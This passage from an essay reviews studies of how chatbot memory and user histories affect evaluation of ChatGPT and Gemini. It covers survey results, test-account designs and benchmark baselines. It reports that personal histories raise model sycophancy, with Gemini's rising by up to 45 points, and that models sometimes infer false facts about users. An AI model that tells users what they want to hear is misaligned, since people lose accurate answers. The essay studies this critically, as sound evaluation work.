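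The memory profile came with an instruction to personalize the reply, which may explain why, in three of the models, the short profile had a larger effect than the full conversations. Some of the conversations' effect was also unrelated to the student. Unrelated, machine-generated conversations of the same length raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama and 9 in Gemini, which is most of the 12-point increase Gemini showed with the student's own conversations.

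One limit of the study is that a model graded the replies, and its grades matched the majority vote of three human annotators 81.5% of the time. Another is that the students' histories came from one continuous conversation on a research website, while a commercial product would select and store information differently.

Other recent results are mixed. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine models on five datasets and found that some effects of personalization depended on the model's role. In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026), adding excerpts from a user's past conversations slightly lowered the scores of the three models tested. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that memory led models to reuse similar framings across related questions. History could therefore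 make answers vary more between users but less for any one user, and a measure of variety between users would miss the second effect.

The products have changed too. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash are several generations old, and the field test took place in April and May 2025, before Google introduced Personal Intelligence in Gemini. The Tesla figures are therefore a reason to measure the effect in current products, but they are not an estimate of its size there.

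### What users want and what they receive

For *Personalization in Practice*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues surveyed 1,200 people in the United States about whether they want this tailoring. Each person saw 20 of 60 possible requests and marked those for which they would want a personalized answer. The most popular choice was what to make for dinner, at 66%. Two requests for help with Python code came last, at 21%.

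They compared these preferences with the replies from a field study of 800 users that had the same design and the same 13 prompts as the one described above, and apparently the same participants. It is therefore not a second, independent test. For seven recommendation questions, they measured personalization as

1 − (average share of users who received each of the five most common answers)

By this measure, ChatGPT and Gemini generally personalized more than users wanted, except for cuisines and dating apps.

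The share of recommendations outside the top five can't be meaningfully compared with the share of people who want a personalized answer. Suppose a chatbot knows nothing about its users and picks five movies at random for each of them from the same list of ten. Each movie reaches about half the users, so about half the recommendations fall outside the top five, and the measure gives about 50% personalization when there is none. The units also differ, since one share is of recommendations and the other is of people.

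ChatGPT suggested both Italian and Mexican food to 378 of the 387 users who got a usable reply about cuisines, and Ethiopian food to only four. A later version of the paper, *Personalization Double Binds*, reports that most of its 22 planned comparisons between men and women or Black and White users found no significant difference. However, ChatGPT and Gemini both suggested different haircuts to men and women. Gemini also suggested different credit cards and neighborhoods, which could raise legal questions about discrimination.

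The later paper's title refers to a dilemma for some users. Black participants rated their worry about stereotyped answers at 6.4 out of 10, compared with 3.6 for White participants. They were also more worried about generic answers (6.2 compared with 4.8). Turning personalization off may protect them from stereotyping but leave them with answers that suit someone else. Testers using clean accounts can see the generic answers, but not stereotyping based on what a product has learned about a user.

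Clean accounts might represent more people if users knew what products stored. In the field study, 68% of ChatGPT users hadn't known that the list of memories existed. After seeing it, 91% said they would use memory, but by the end only 26% chose to keep personalization on. The survey may have encouraged that change, because participants were told to turn memory on for the study and that they would be shown how to turn it off.

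### Four kinds of test account

An evaluator can use clean accounts, invent histories, recruit real users or study data that users donate. Each option answers a different question.

| Option | Question it answers | Cost to privacy | Cost to realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accounts | What does a user with no history get? | Very low | Leaves out the effects of history |
| Invented histories | How does a chosen history change the answers? | Low if the history is fictional | The history may be too tidy or too obvious |
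| Real users' accounts | What do these users get now? | High, because replies can reveal personal details | Few prompts, volunteers only, and copying errors |
| Donated data | What do products store about people, and how do models respond to real histories? | Very high, because whole conversations change hands | Replaying a history leaves out the product's own memory system |

Invented histories are the easiest way to include history in a large test, but they can exaggerate its effects. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues added the sentence "Keep in mind that I am Black" to a request for movies, a method from Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues' *Stereotype or Personalization?*. GPT-4o mini then recommended *Black Panther* every time, compared with 6% of the time when they said the user was White. In the field study, it recommended the movie to one of 400 ChatGPT users, half of whom were Black.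 Telling the model to consider the user's race is a much stronger cue than a year of ordinary chats.

Invented histories can also hide errors that models make with real ones. The Language Interaction Lab (2026) found that models working from real chats sometimes inferred false facts about users, for example by treating details in a cover letter request as the user's own work experience. Such errors "barely exist in synthetic data", because the researcher writes down the user's traits correctly.

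Testing with real accounts avoids both problems but limits how many questions researchers can ask. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues asked only 13 because pilot participants tired of longer surveys. They also withheld the full replies to the recommendation questions, which often contained personal details. Other researchers therefore can't check those replies, and they can't repeat the test because the accounts have since changed.

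Asking the chatbot what it knows about a user doesn't help much. Of 251 participants who had entered their name in ChatGPT's settings, 39% got the reply that it didn't know their name.

Donated data can show where a memory came from. ChatGPT's exported records mark each update to memory, so *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) could compare each update with the user's message just before it. The paper looked for requests to remember something, in languages including English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu. Testers can't do this with a clean account because it has no memories to trace, and an invented history would show them only how the product handles that history.

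The privacy risk is considerable. In the donated records that Dash and colleagues studied, 28% of memories contained personal data as defined by EU law, and 52% contained psychological insights about the user. Memories can also describe friends and children who never agreed to take part.

People who donate their saved memories may differ from those who refuse. In the field study, 21% of ChatGPT users with saved memories shared them without extra pay, and 44% did so for $0.40. A small payment can enlarge the sample, but more than half still declined the $0.40 offer, and their memories may have been more sensitive.

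Researchers can also build their own chat service and control its memory. In *MemUse* (2026), people chatted about their own lives for at least an hour a month, and each session used one of seven memory settings, chosen at random. Random assignment lets researchers attribute differences in users' ratings to memory. However, every setting included a summary of earlier conversations, so the experiment could compare more memory with less but not with none. It also tested the researchers' own system, which may behave differently from ChatGPT or Gemini.

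### Whether benchmarks should include history

Wang, Ho and Koyejo want benchmarks to include simulated users and want companies to give researchers anonymized or realistic synthetic profiles. Their strongest argument is that a model for teaching children might pass a test of separate questions but become less factual or less safe as it accumulates memories of a child. Jain and colleagues' results support the general concern, since a test without history would have missed a 45-point increase in Gemini's sycophancy.

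Whole subjects may also remain untested. In April 2026, CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* reported that no study had directly tested how personalization affects the news and news sources that chatbots present. Testers can't measure that effect with clean accounts, however many prompts they use.

The argument for a fixed baseline is that the effect of context can't be measured without one. Jain and colleagues could attribute the increase to added context only because they knew Gemini's rate without it was 30%. *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (2026) recommends that memory benchmarks include no-context results for comparison. A fixed baseline also makes it easier to compare this year's models with last year's, because if both the model and the histories change, a lower score could come from either.

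No choice of chat history is neutral, either. A benchmark that uses students' histories may not predict the responses retired people get, and a company could favor its own product by choosing histories that its memory system handles well. Publishing the histories would let others check the choice, but developers could then tune their products to those histories.

A clean account is the right baseline, but results from it alone can't support a claim about regular users. History has been shown to affect sycophancy and recommendations, or plausibly does, so benchmarks for them should report a clean score and separate scores for several fixed histories. There is less evidence that history affects answers to factual questions, so a smaller test with histories may be enough to decide whether the full test needs them.

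Separate scores are more useful than one average, because the average depends on how common each history is, which nobody outside the companies knows for ChatGPT or Gemini. In the example with products A and B, a reader with both scores for each product can work out which is better for new users, for people with that history, or for any mixture of the two.
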